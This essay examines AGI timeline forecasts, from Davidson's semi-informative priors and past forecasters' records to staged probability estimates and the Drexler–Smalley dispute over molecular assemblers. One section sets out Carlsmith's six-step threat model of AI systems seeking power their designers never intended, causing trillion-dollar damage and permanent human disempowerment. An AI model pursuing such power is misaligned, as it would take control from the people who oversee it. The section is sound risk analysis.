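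Aaronson draws a different lesson. He had thought that "thousands of years, for all I know" expressed radical uncertainty, but he had placed the burden of proof only on people who said a dramatic change would happen, not on those who said it wouldn't. He thinks most of the world made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020.

He was far from radical uncertainty, as simple arithmetic shows. Someone whose uncertainty really is in the exponent would think the wait could be anything from ten years to ten thousand, with each factor of ten equally likely. They would give a one-in-three chance to each of 10–100 years, 100–1,000 years and 1,000–10,000 years, and so a one-in-three chance to superhuman AI within a century. That is compatible with "plausibly thousands of years", but hardly anyone listening to the podcast would have guessed it.

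### What ignorance alone implies

The range from ten to ten thousand years was arbitrary. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) looks for a more principled starting point. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

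In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Let 1/a be your credence, before anyone starts, that the first year will succeed. Each failure makes you a little more pessimistic, and after n failures your credence in success next year is 1/(n+a). The chance of failing next year is therefore (n+a−1)/(n+a), the year after that (n+a)/(n+a+1), and so on. When you multiply these fractions together for m years, nearly everything cancels, which leaves

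chance of success within m more years = 1 − (n+a−1)/(n+m+a−1)

When Aaronson wrote his post in 2008, n was 52. His deadline was a century, so m is 100. If a is 2, the chance of AGI by 2108 is 1 − 53/153, or about 65%. If a is 300, it is 1 − 351/451, or about 22%.

| First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2108, seen from 2008 | Further wait for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 65% | 53 years |
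| 1/100 | 40% | 151 years |
| 1/300 | 22% | 351 years |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1,051 years |

The choice of a matters far more than the 52 years of failure. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a = 2 to represent complete ignorance, in his case about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Davidson rejects that value for AGI because it implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten, which is far too high for an ambitious research project. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of each trial, which is arbitrary. It drops to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

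He picks a first-year chance by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He finds ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build the most informative comparison. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. All eleven succeeded, which makes the odds look better than they are, and after allowing for that he suggests a first-year chance of about 1/300, or a 25% chance in the first century of work. Two other comparisons set upper limits. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that would transform society, and he expects fewer than one of them to arrive every twenty years, so no single one can have very good odds. This gives a limit of about 1/100. Technologies that did transform work and society have also been very rare, which gives a limit of about 1/130.

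The fourth comparison is with mathematics. AI Impacts found that mathematicians resolve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. Davidson considers this the best data and the least relevant, because proving a theorem is not much like building an AGI. But it was Aaronson who compared the two. With a = 170, the formula gives a 31% chance of AGI by 2108 and an even chance within 221 years of his post. That is a long wait, though a good deal shorter than "many more centuries or millennia". (Aaronson could fairly reply that P versus NP is much harder than the average notable conjecture.)

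Davidson settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

The formula also shows what somebody has to believe to share Aaronson's guess. If the chance of AGI reaches 50% only a thousand years after 2008, a must be about 950. The decades of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/950 to about 1/1,000, so nearly all the pessimism must predate the research. Davidson makes the same point about 2036, arguing that a credence much below 5% would have to come from a belief, formed before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Aaronson's reason for such a belief was that AI would have to repeat a billion years of evolution. That is a claim about how hard the problem is, and it needs its own evidence.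 Even a person who holds it should allow about a 9% chance of AGI within the century.

The method is flawed because the only evidence it uses is how long we have gone without AGI. With a = 300, the chance of AGI by 2108 fell from 22% in 2008 to 18% in 2026, simply because eighteen more years had passed without it. Someone using the method would have become more sceptical over the same years in which Aaronson became less sceptical.

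Counting effort instead of years helps somewhat. Davidson also treats each 1% increase in the total work of AI researchers, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, as one trial. Both have grown quickly, so each recent year contains many trials. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computing power. When he combines the three and allows some probability that AGI is impossible, he gets 8% by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%).

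None of these versions takes account of what AI systems can do. Davidson left that out on purpose because he wanted a starting estimate that could then be adjusted for other evidence. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that the method makes little sense for a project when people know what fraction of the work is already done. Nobody knows that fraction for AGI, but people who follow the field know more than the man in isolation.

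### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters who use more evidence should do better, provided they can tell what it means. The early record is discouraging. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. He and Sotala expected poor results, because experts learn to predict well through quick feedback, and no one forecasting human-level AI had ever had any.

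They found expert predictions fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. The 15 predictions in the database that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

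Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a spreadsheet column that they had apparently read as "is this person an expert?" The column actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one possible method. Kurzweil, Good and several others therefore appeared in both groups, so it isn't surprising that the groups' predictions were similar. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

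Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers who worked on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers the figures were 27% and 23%, and for futurists 47% and 20%. The data are sparse, but the difference makes sense, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose it as a career. People who publish predictions may likewise expect AGI sooner than those who don't. When the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed a larger group of researchers in the 1970s, most apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and it had not arrived by then.

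The preference for dates about twenty years away remained after the correction, so an AI forecaster's prediction of "twenty years" is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. The preference doesn't mean that AGI is more than twenty years away, because forecasters who predict "twenty years" every year will eventually be right, twenty years before AGI is built.

Kurzweil is easier to score because he made many dated predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* divided his 1999 predictions about 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers assessed. They judged about as many right as wrong. A group of 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements from his predictions about 2019. Slashdot reported that they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide about 10%.

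Those scores are rough, partly because some of the statements were so vague that their score depended on how generously they were read. A commenter on the *Assessing Kurzweil* results pointed out that misreadings tend to hurt the forecaster, because most random claims about the future are false. Timing also affected the scores. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place at a distance, which was false in 2019 but close to true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been ready for years. Several of his worst failures concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

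So Kurzweil was usually too early about what people would own and use. That record is a limited guide to his date for a computer that passes the Turing test, which now looks far better than it did in 1999. Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wrote in a comment on Aaronson's post that some of Kurzweil's predictions seem to him wildly optimistic and badly supported, but that many earlier ones came true, more than Norvig's own did. Norvig said he had slowly been moving towards Kurzweil's side.

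The most impressive forecast on record is an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, describing each year up to 2026. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had predicted that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to cover training costs of over $100 million, and that America and China would fight over chips. He also predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work for longer, write notes to themselves and pass tasks to one another. For 2026, he predicted the age of the AI assistant.

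He also got things wrong. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate political camps, each with its own technology. He thought new chip factories would open sooner than they did and that the chip shortage would ease in 2024. He underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

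This was a friendly conversation with no numerical score, and people went back to the essay partly because it had done so well. Many other essays from 2021 have not been revisited. Kokotajlo says he was lucky with the exact years. Collier, who describes herself as a moderate by instinct, still came away worried, because bold forecasters had done better on AI than sensible ones. Kokotajlo agrees, though he admits that a few people at the leading companies expected AGI by now and were wrong.

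A more systematic study, described by 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, supports the same conclusion. It checked forecasts that people with fairly short timelines made at the start of 2025. On average, they were about right on how well AI would do in tests, but they badly underestimated revenue. They expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow two and a half times, to $16 billion, and it grew almost fivefold, to $30 billion.

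Sceptics underestimated what software would do, and several enthusiasts overestimated how quickly people would build or adopt physical things. Collier suggests that people who are bullish about AI generally make the second mistake. Kokotajlo calls this a myth, saying he predicted that there would be no self-driving cars and made only one large mistake of that kind, about chip factories. There are too few forecasts to settle the disagreement, but having forecast AI well is no reason to trust somebody's dates for molecular nanotechnology, which has fallen far behind schedule.

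### The evidence a sceptic has to meet

AI sceptics have much more to account for in 2026 than in 2008, when they could point to robots that had only just learned to pass a ball. According to 80,000 Hours, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. METR has tracked the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Older models failed almost every task longer than about ten minutes, however much time they had to think, while newer ones can often complete tasks that take people hours.

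Costs fell as well. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question on computing to pass ARC-AGI-1, a test made up of reasoning puzzles that were hard for AI but easy for most people. A year later it matched that result for $11 per question.

Limits in the same evidence persuaded many people in 2025 to expect AGI later. More than two-thirds of the improvement in "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, seems to have come from giving them more time to think. Companies could go from almost no thinking time to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to repeat that increase many times. In some cases an AI agent cost as much per hour as a human engineer. Models trained on mathematics and code also didn't become good at booking flights or organising events, where it is harder to check whether an answer is right, and they didn't learn on the job as a new employee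 does.

80,000 Hours is unsure how much weight to give the limits of the current method for improving AI, because companies have found a new method each time an earlier one ran into diminishing returns. They first made models bigger, then trained them on human feedback, then gave them more time to think. A sceptic who points to the current method's limits is probably right about them, but still has to explain why nobody will find another method.

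By February 2026 opinion had swung back, after new models proved much better at long programming tasks. It wasn't clear then whether the technology was improving faster or had simply become good enough for ordinary work. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which favours the first explanation, at least for that company and for tasks that are easy to check.

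Somebody who starts from ignorance, with a = 300, would in 2026 put the chance of AGI by 2108 at 18%, or odds of 2 to 9. How far the progress since 2012 should move them depends on how much more likely that progress would be in a world that gets AGI by 2108 than in one that doesn't. If it is twice as likely, the odds become 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. If it is five times as likely, they become 10 to 9, or 53%, and if it is twenty times as likely, the chance rises to 82%.

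Nobody can measure that factor, but it is more useful to argue about than whether AGI feels close. A low factor is reasonable if you think exciting progress in AI often leads to a dead end. In 2023 many of Aaronson's academic colleagues thought language models would soon plateau as companies ran out of internet text, and would never produce fundamentally new ideas. A high factor is reasonable if you are struck by how general the progress has been, since one kind of system now holds conversations, writes software and helps with research. If you start at 18%, you need a factor below 4.5 to still think AGI by 2108 is less likely than not. Someone who in 2008 expected the work to take a thousand years starts at about 7.5%, and could still think so with any factor up to twelve.

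### What forecasters expect, and of what

Most published forecasts now give dates within a decade or so, but they don't all concern the same event.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *The Singularity Is Far*, 2008 | Human-level AI | Many more centuries or millennia |
| Davidson, 2021 | AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100, ignoring evidence of how close AI is |
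| Metaculus, a forecasting site, in January 2026 | First general AI system devised, tested and publicly announced | November 2033 |
| The host of 80,000 Hours, January 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Very surprising in 2027, plausible by 2029 or 2030 |
| Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two prominent sceptics, in 2025 | AI that could replicate a human worker | About ten years away |

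The Metaculus date shows how unstable these numbers are. It was July 2031 at the beginning of 2025, and it moved more than two years later during that year, shortly before opinion changed again. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. They later pushed their estimate back by one to two years. Their model had left out the tendency of improvements to get harder to find. Even when they published the scenario, they expected an AI that outperforms human programmers to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in the story.

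The sceptics' views are more telling. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher cited by 80,000 Hours, observed in 2025 that people like Marcus and LeCun used to say AGI was decades away, if it was possible at all. Today's sceptical position would have seemed enthusiastic in 2008. None of these forecasts is for superintelligence, which could take months or many years to reach from AGI, depending on the returns to research.

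The chance may also be spread unevenly over the coming years, contrary to what the simple formula assumes. AI has grown partly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from other uses. 80,000 Hours calculates that if this continues, AI will be using so much of all three by about 2032 that little will be left to take. By then the next model might cost a trillion dollars to train, and investors would want good evidence that it could replace human labour. If AGI hasn't arrived by that time, progress would depend on building more chip factories and better chips, and the chance of success would probably fall each year.

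## Predictions that depend on many steps

A forecast for AGI covers one event, but the singularity narrative depends on several. Somebody has to build an AGI, the AGI has to lead to superintelligence, somebody or something has to make a molecular factory work, and people have to use it to end disease and scarcity. Even if each event is quite likely once the one before it has happened, the whole sequence could still be improbable.

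### Why a detailed story feels likely

A combination of events can never be more probable than any one of them. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives the example of Joe Biden losing office and Kamala Harris succeeding him as president. That combination could not have been more probable than Harris becoming president by any route, including winning an election.

People break this rule easily. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which students read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% of them thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how well each description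 fitted Linda. Adding feminism improves the fit but lowers the probability. They called the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Some critics replied that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids that problem because each group saw only its own question. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group, mostly professional analysts, how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would happen. The second group's estimates were about three times as high. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

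Each event or date added to a story about AI makes the story less probable, even though it can make it seem more believable. A forecast of superintelligence by 2100 may seem more believable if it also says that a company will automate its research in 2029 and that its AI will design a molecular factory five years later, because each event explains the next.

### Multiplying the steps

The probability that every step in a sequence happens is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If there are ten steps and each of these probabilities is 60%, the result is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If the first is 60% but the other nine are 90%, the result is 0.6 × 0.9⁹, or 23%, almost forty times as high.

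Such a large difference can arise even if nobody is an optimist. If a bag holds two coins, one with heads on both sides and one with tails on both, you might draw one without looking and toss it ten times. Before you start, each toss has a 50% chance of heads, and multiplying those ten chances gives about one in a thousand. The real chance of ten heads is 50%, because every toss will land the same way as the first. Disputes about long chains of steps are therefore mostly about how much success at one step should change your estimate of the chance of success at the next.

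### Ten steps to machines that do nearly all work

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) in a competition on the future of AI. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour, including any robot bodies. They also required the machines to be in use on a large scale.

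| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Somebody finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
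| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by advising people to slow down | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Their doubts about algorithms came from tasks AI had failed at for decades, such as driving reliably and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. The second step reflects how people learn skilled work, by trying one thing after another for twenty or thirty years. An AI chef that has to learn from each soufflé before baking the next can't bake a hundred any faster than a person can. For the third step, they estimated that a brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Matching that on 2023 hardware would have cost about $1 million an hour, and they expected better hardware to cut the cost by at most a factor of 100 within fifteen years. Any further savings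 would have to come from more efficient software.

The last five steps, which require avoiding interruptions, have a combined probability of 38%. Even if all five were certain, the overall probability would be only about 1%. The third step lowers the total most and is the easiest to check in late 2026, because it concerns a price. In 2025, the AI agents that cost as much per hour as a human engineer couldn't do everything an engineer does, so they didn't satisfy the step. But adding the missing abilities would have to raise the cost roughly ten-thousandfold to reach $1 million an hour, so the 16% probability given to this step now looks too low.

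The second step has partly come true in software, but by 2025 it hadn't done so in work that is harder to check, such as booking flights. Some of the evidence behind the first step is weaker now that Waymo, one of the struggling companies cited, sells driverless rides in several American cities. Waymo's progress doesn't show that the algorithms for everything else will follow.

It is too early to judge the predictions about robots and chip factories. No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development since 2023, but this is weak evidence about the next sixteen years. If the 30% risk of a derailing war were spread evenly over the whole period, three and a half years without one would raise the chance of avoiding one from 70% to only about 74%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected the danger of war to grow as AGI came closer.

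Treating the first three steps as certain raises the total to about 10%. The remaining doubt is almost entirely about robots, factories and politics, not machine intelligence. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence about the likelihood of AGI in the usual sense, or of superintelligence, which could exist while costing far more than a human worker. The same two sceptics called even their demanding kind of AGI "rather likely" by 2100, which is hard to reconcile with Aaronson's guess of many centuries.

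### Six steps to a catastrophe

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power their designers never meant them to have would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He considered systems that can plan, understand their situation, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

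| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
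| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith made this estimate public in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. Modest increases at several steps can produce a change of that size. For example, raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the product.

His argument relies less than Good's on rapid self-improvement, so someone who doubts that AI will improve itself quickly has less reason to reject it.

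### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks estimates like these tend to be too low, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance of surviving each stage, Trump had about a 2% chance of winning. By late March 2016 prediction markets put his chance at 75%, which implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Most people would have thought those two numbers overconfident, but anybody who refuses to use probabilities that high can push the probability of almost anything towards zero by listing more stages.

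Another mistake is to treat the stages as independent. Even forecasters who know that the stages are linked tend to adjust the later probabilities too little because, as *The multiple stage fallacy* observes, imagining that Trump has won four stages changes your mind less than watching him win them. Forecasters may also overlook other routes to the outcome, and so call a step necessary when it is optional.

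The number of steps is partly the author's choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument differently, with a separate precondition that some AI systems know whether they are in training or in use. Splitting a step shouldn't change the overall probability. A step with a 65% chance could become two steps of about 81% each. But a cautious person might give each of the two 70%, which would lower their combined probability to 49% without any new evidence.

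Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and admitted that any framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". But they denied that they had neglected other routes or failed to condition each probability on the earlier steps. They have a good case on other routes, because their steps are general and they firmly assume only that chips will be made of transistors in expensive factories. They also gave some steps 90% or 95%, though none of the five technical steps got more than 60%. If all five had 80% and the others stayed the same, the total would be about 12%.

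Their conditional probabilities are harder to defend. By the fourth step, the imagined world already has AGIs that learn faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour. Huge numbers of them could design robots and chip factories, so 60% and 46% seem low unless the AGIs arrive just before the deadline. But cheap AGIs could still be scarce, which would support the low estimates. Replacing a billion workers for 2,000 hours a year at $25 an hour would cost $50 trillion a year, nearly half of what the world now produces. An overall probability of a few per cent is easier to defend than 0.4%, but the event they describe would still be unlikely by 2043.

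The fallacy may also affect Carlsmith's estimate, and correcting it would raise the chance of catastrophe. His 5% covers only one route, and he says that AI could cause catastrophes in other ways. It is less clear that he set the probabilities of the later steps too low. A trillion dollars of damage from AI might be a sign that people were losing control, or it might frighten governments into stopping in time. Success at one step can make the next less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also assumed this when they expected progress towards AGI to bring more regulation and a greater risk of war.

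*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, which is to list many routes to an event and treat them as independent. If each of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence had an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 59%. If the same obstacle could block all four, the chance could be as low as 20%.

### When "if" turns into "then"

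A staged estimate at least keeps every uncertainty in view. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher who later dismissed the whole singularity story, criticises writers who lose sight of one. Their sentences begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that demands attention now. For example, they argue that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies. In a more extreme case, the reasonable thought that withholding immortality might be like murder, if we could ever provide it, becomes an accusation against anyone who doubts the research today. In both cases the speaker treats the first step as certain without saying so.

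Nordmann objected partly because ethical concern is scarce. People debating thought-reading machines were neglecting deep-brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' moods. He contrasted this with global warming, where the public and politicians satisfied themselves that the trend was real before looking for ways to slow it.

His scepticism didn't always serve him well. He mocked a workshop's draft minutes for extrapolating from brain implants that let paralysed people spell five letters a minute to something close to the speed of speech by 2020. In 2023 a Stanford team led by Francis Willett reported an implant that turned a woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but much closer than his objections suggested. (He was right that this isn't mind-reading, since the implant picks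 up signals for moving the mouth and tongue.)

He also accused Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof when Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption". Aaronson's later regrets about the burden of proof suggest that Bostrom's claim has held up better than the criticism.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the concern about speculation is a distraction. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, science would go without ethical guidance and they could not take on some of the most important ethical projects. In her view, ethicists should concentrate on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, which may include preparing for an unlikely event if it would be bad enough.

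Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered arguments of this kind by saying that attention given to remote scenarios is not available for nearer ones. But that is a reason to compare the options, which Roache wanted too. The record of early ethical work is mixed. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, think that "grey goo", the fear that self-replicating machines would consume the world, probably distracted ethicists from questions such as whether nanoparticles are toxic. They think better of the Human Genome Project, which spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. Its medical benefits came much later than enthusiasts had predicted, but the early ethical work helped to produce useful guidelines and laws.

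Waiting also has a drawback. In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can steer a technology most easily when it is new, but that is also when they know least about its effects. He argues that Nordmann's criticism applies to claims to know the future, and much less to exercises in which people question how plausible and desirable different futures are.

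Roache is right that a scenario can deserve attention without being likely. But following her advice still requires asking how likely it is, so Nordmann's complaint about people who skip that question stands. He suggested judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by whether it guides research that somebody currently funds. AI that does AI research now passes that test, because OpenAI is working towards it and has set a date. A plan for the economy after molecular factories still assumes that the factories will be built, and some versions also assume that a superintelligence will exist to design them.

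## Whether machines could build things atom by atom

Every plan that relies on molecular factories assumes that a machine can make a chosen chemical bond by pressing a molecule onto a chosen spot. Scientists argued for decades about whether this was possible, with very little experimental evidence. In May 2026 a Canadian company reported doing it hundreds of times with carbon, so some of the old objections can now be checked against a result.

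### Drexler's design

Drexler set out the design in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT. A stiff arm about 100 nanometres long, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair, does the chemistry. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long.) The arm works in a vacuum and repeats a short cycle:

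1. A conveyor delivers a small reactive molecule, which the arm holds at its tip.
2. The arm moves the tip to a chosen site on the unfinished product.
3. It presses the molecule against the site until a bond forms.
4. It pulls back. The bond between the molecule and the tip breaks, and the new atoms stay behind.
5. The empty tip goes back for another molecule.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces Drexler's example of adding a carbon atom to a product. The tip of the arm holds the atom by a double bond and pushes it into a strained double bond on the product, along a path with no energy barrier. The double bond to the tip consists of two different kinds of bond, so the arm releases the atom by twisting 90 degrees to break one and then pulling to break the other.

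A factory would contain huge numbers of these arms under computer control. Larger devices would join the small parts into bigger ones until the product was large enough to see. Drexler expected each arm to complete around a million steps a second, about as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1.

He expected such reliability because the machine's arm would bring each molecule only to the intended site, leaving it few chances to react with anything else. In a flask, molecules collide at random, and a chemist has to rely on some sites being more reactive than others.

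### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes. He made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first was that a machine must control all the atoms around the reaction site as well as the one it is adding, and the fingers it would need for this, being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one would not come off in the right place.

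Drexler answered in an open letter, which Baum published in 2003 with the exchange that followed. He said that his machines would work without such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds hold their atoms in place. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, also joins molecules in a specific order without gripping each atom.

Smalley agreed that a machine could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme. But he said that enzymes work in water, and that no living thing makes a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

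Smalley's argument was weak. Chemists had known since 1984 that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water, and Drexler wasn't proposing to use enzymes anyway. Smalley was attacking the self-copying assembler of 1986, but by then Drexler was defending the factory design of 1992. Drexler replied that this factory would contain no living cells or swarms of roaming nanobots, and that groups of atoms fixed next to the reaction site could do much of what a solvent or catalyst does.

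Smalley made a better objection in his last letter, where he wrote that you can't get the reaction you want by pushing two molecules together along a few directions, any more than you can make two people fall in love by pushing them together. Every atom involved has to move in the right way, and most of the time some other reaction will happen. Drexler had said that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, an engineer could choose another set or another product. Smalley suspected that the reactions that worked reliably would make a "very, very short list".

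Neither man could settle that by argument. Drexler relied on calculations for some reactions and Smalley on his experience, as a chemist, of reactions going wrong. There was already a little evidence, limited to one element on one surface, that mechanical force could break and form the bonds of single atoms. Earlier in 2003, a Japanese team led by Noriaki Oyabu had reported pulling a single silicon atom out of a surface, and putting one back, by pressing with a microscope tip.

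### Heat and stiffness

The physicist Richard Jones objected to the machinery more than to the chemistry. In a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted by the Foresight Institute, he described conditions inside a living cell. At that scale, water behaves like thick molasses, and its molecules constantly batter every component, making it bend and shake at random (Brownian motion). Surfaces that come close to each other tend to stick. The soft machines in cells evolved to use the shaking and the stickiness, but Jones thought nobody knew whether rigid machines could survive there.

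Jones wrote in his book *Soft Machines* that he did not think Drexler's approach contradicted any physical law, only that some of its supporters underestimated Brownian motion and surface forces. The magazine's contents page carried the line that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics", a claim Jones didn't make.

How much Brownian motion matters depends on how stiff the arm is. Suppose a spring of stiffness k<sub>s</sub> holds the tip in place. Heat gives the tip an average energy of ½kT in each direction, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The energy stored in a spring stretched by a distance x is ½k<sub>s</sub>x². Setting the average of this equal to ½kT gives the typical distance σ by which the tip strays:

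σ = √(kT / k<sub>s</sub>)

At room temperature, the thermal energy kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which makes an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre stray by about 0.02 nanometres. An arm a hundred times softer, closer to the stiffness of a protein, strays by about 0.2 nanometres.

| Temperature | Stiff arm (10 N/m) | Soft, protein-like arm (0.1 N/m) |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature (300 K) | 0.02 nm | 0.2 nm |
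| Liquid nitrogen (77 K) | 0.01 nm | 0.1 nm |
| Liquid helium (4 K) | 0.002 nm | 0.02 nm |

(The formula leaves out quantum vibration, which adds slightly to the figures at 4 K.)

At room temperature, the soft arm strays by more than the length of a carbon bond. If a step fails whenever the tip is more than half a bond length off in a given direction, the soft arm will fail about seven times in ten and the stiff one roughly once in 5,000. Even the stiff arm's rate would be far too high for a product with billions of atoms. If the reaction tolerates an error of a whole bond length, the stiff arm will fail only once in several trillion steps. So the stiffness Drexler assumed could be enough, but only for reactions that tolerate fairly large errors in position.

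Everything from the base of the arm to the reacting atom also has to be stiff. If a molecule with a stiffness of 0.1 N/m sits at the end of an arm with one of 10 N/m, the combination is about as soft as the molecule alone. But heat doesn't rule out the idea. Microscopes already hold a tip steady to a fraction of an atom's width at room temperature, and in 2008 a team led by Yoshiaki Sugimoto used one to swap single atoms between the tip and a surface at that temperature.

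### Jones's other objections

Drexler's factory would work in a vacuum, so water molecules would not batter it. Jones then asked how the factory could take in raw materials without letting in stray molecules that would clog it. He also argued that if such machines worked only in a cold vacuum, their economic importance would be "virtually nil".

That conclusion is too strong. Chip factories already carry out many steps in a vacuum, and people use the chips at room temperature in the open air. A molecular factory could do the same if its products were stable outside. Jones's point does count against medical robots, which would have to work in blood.

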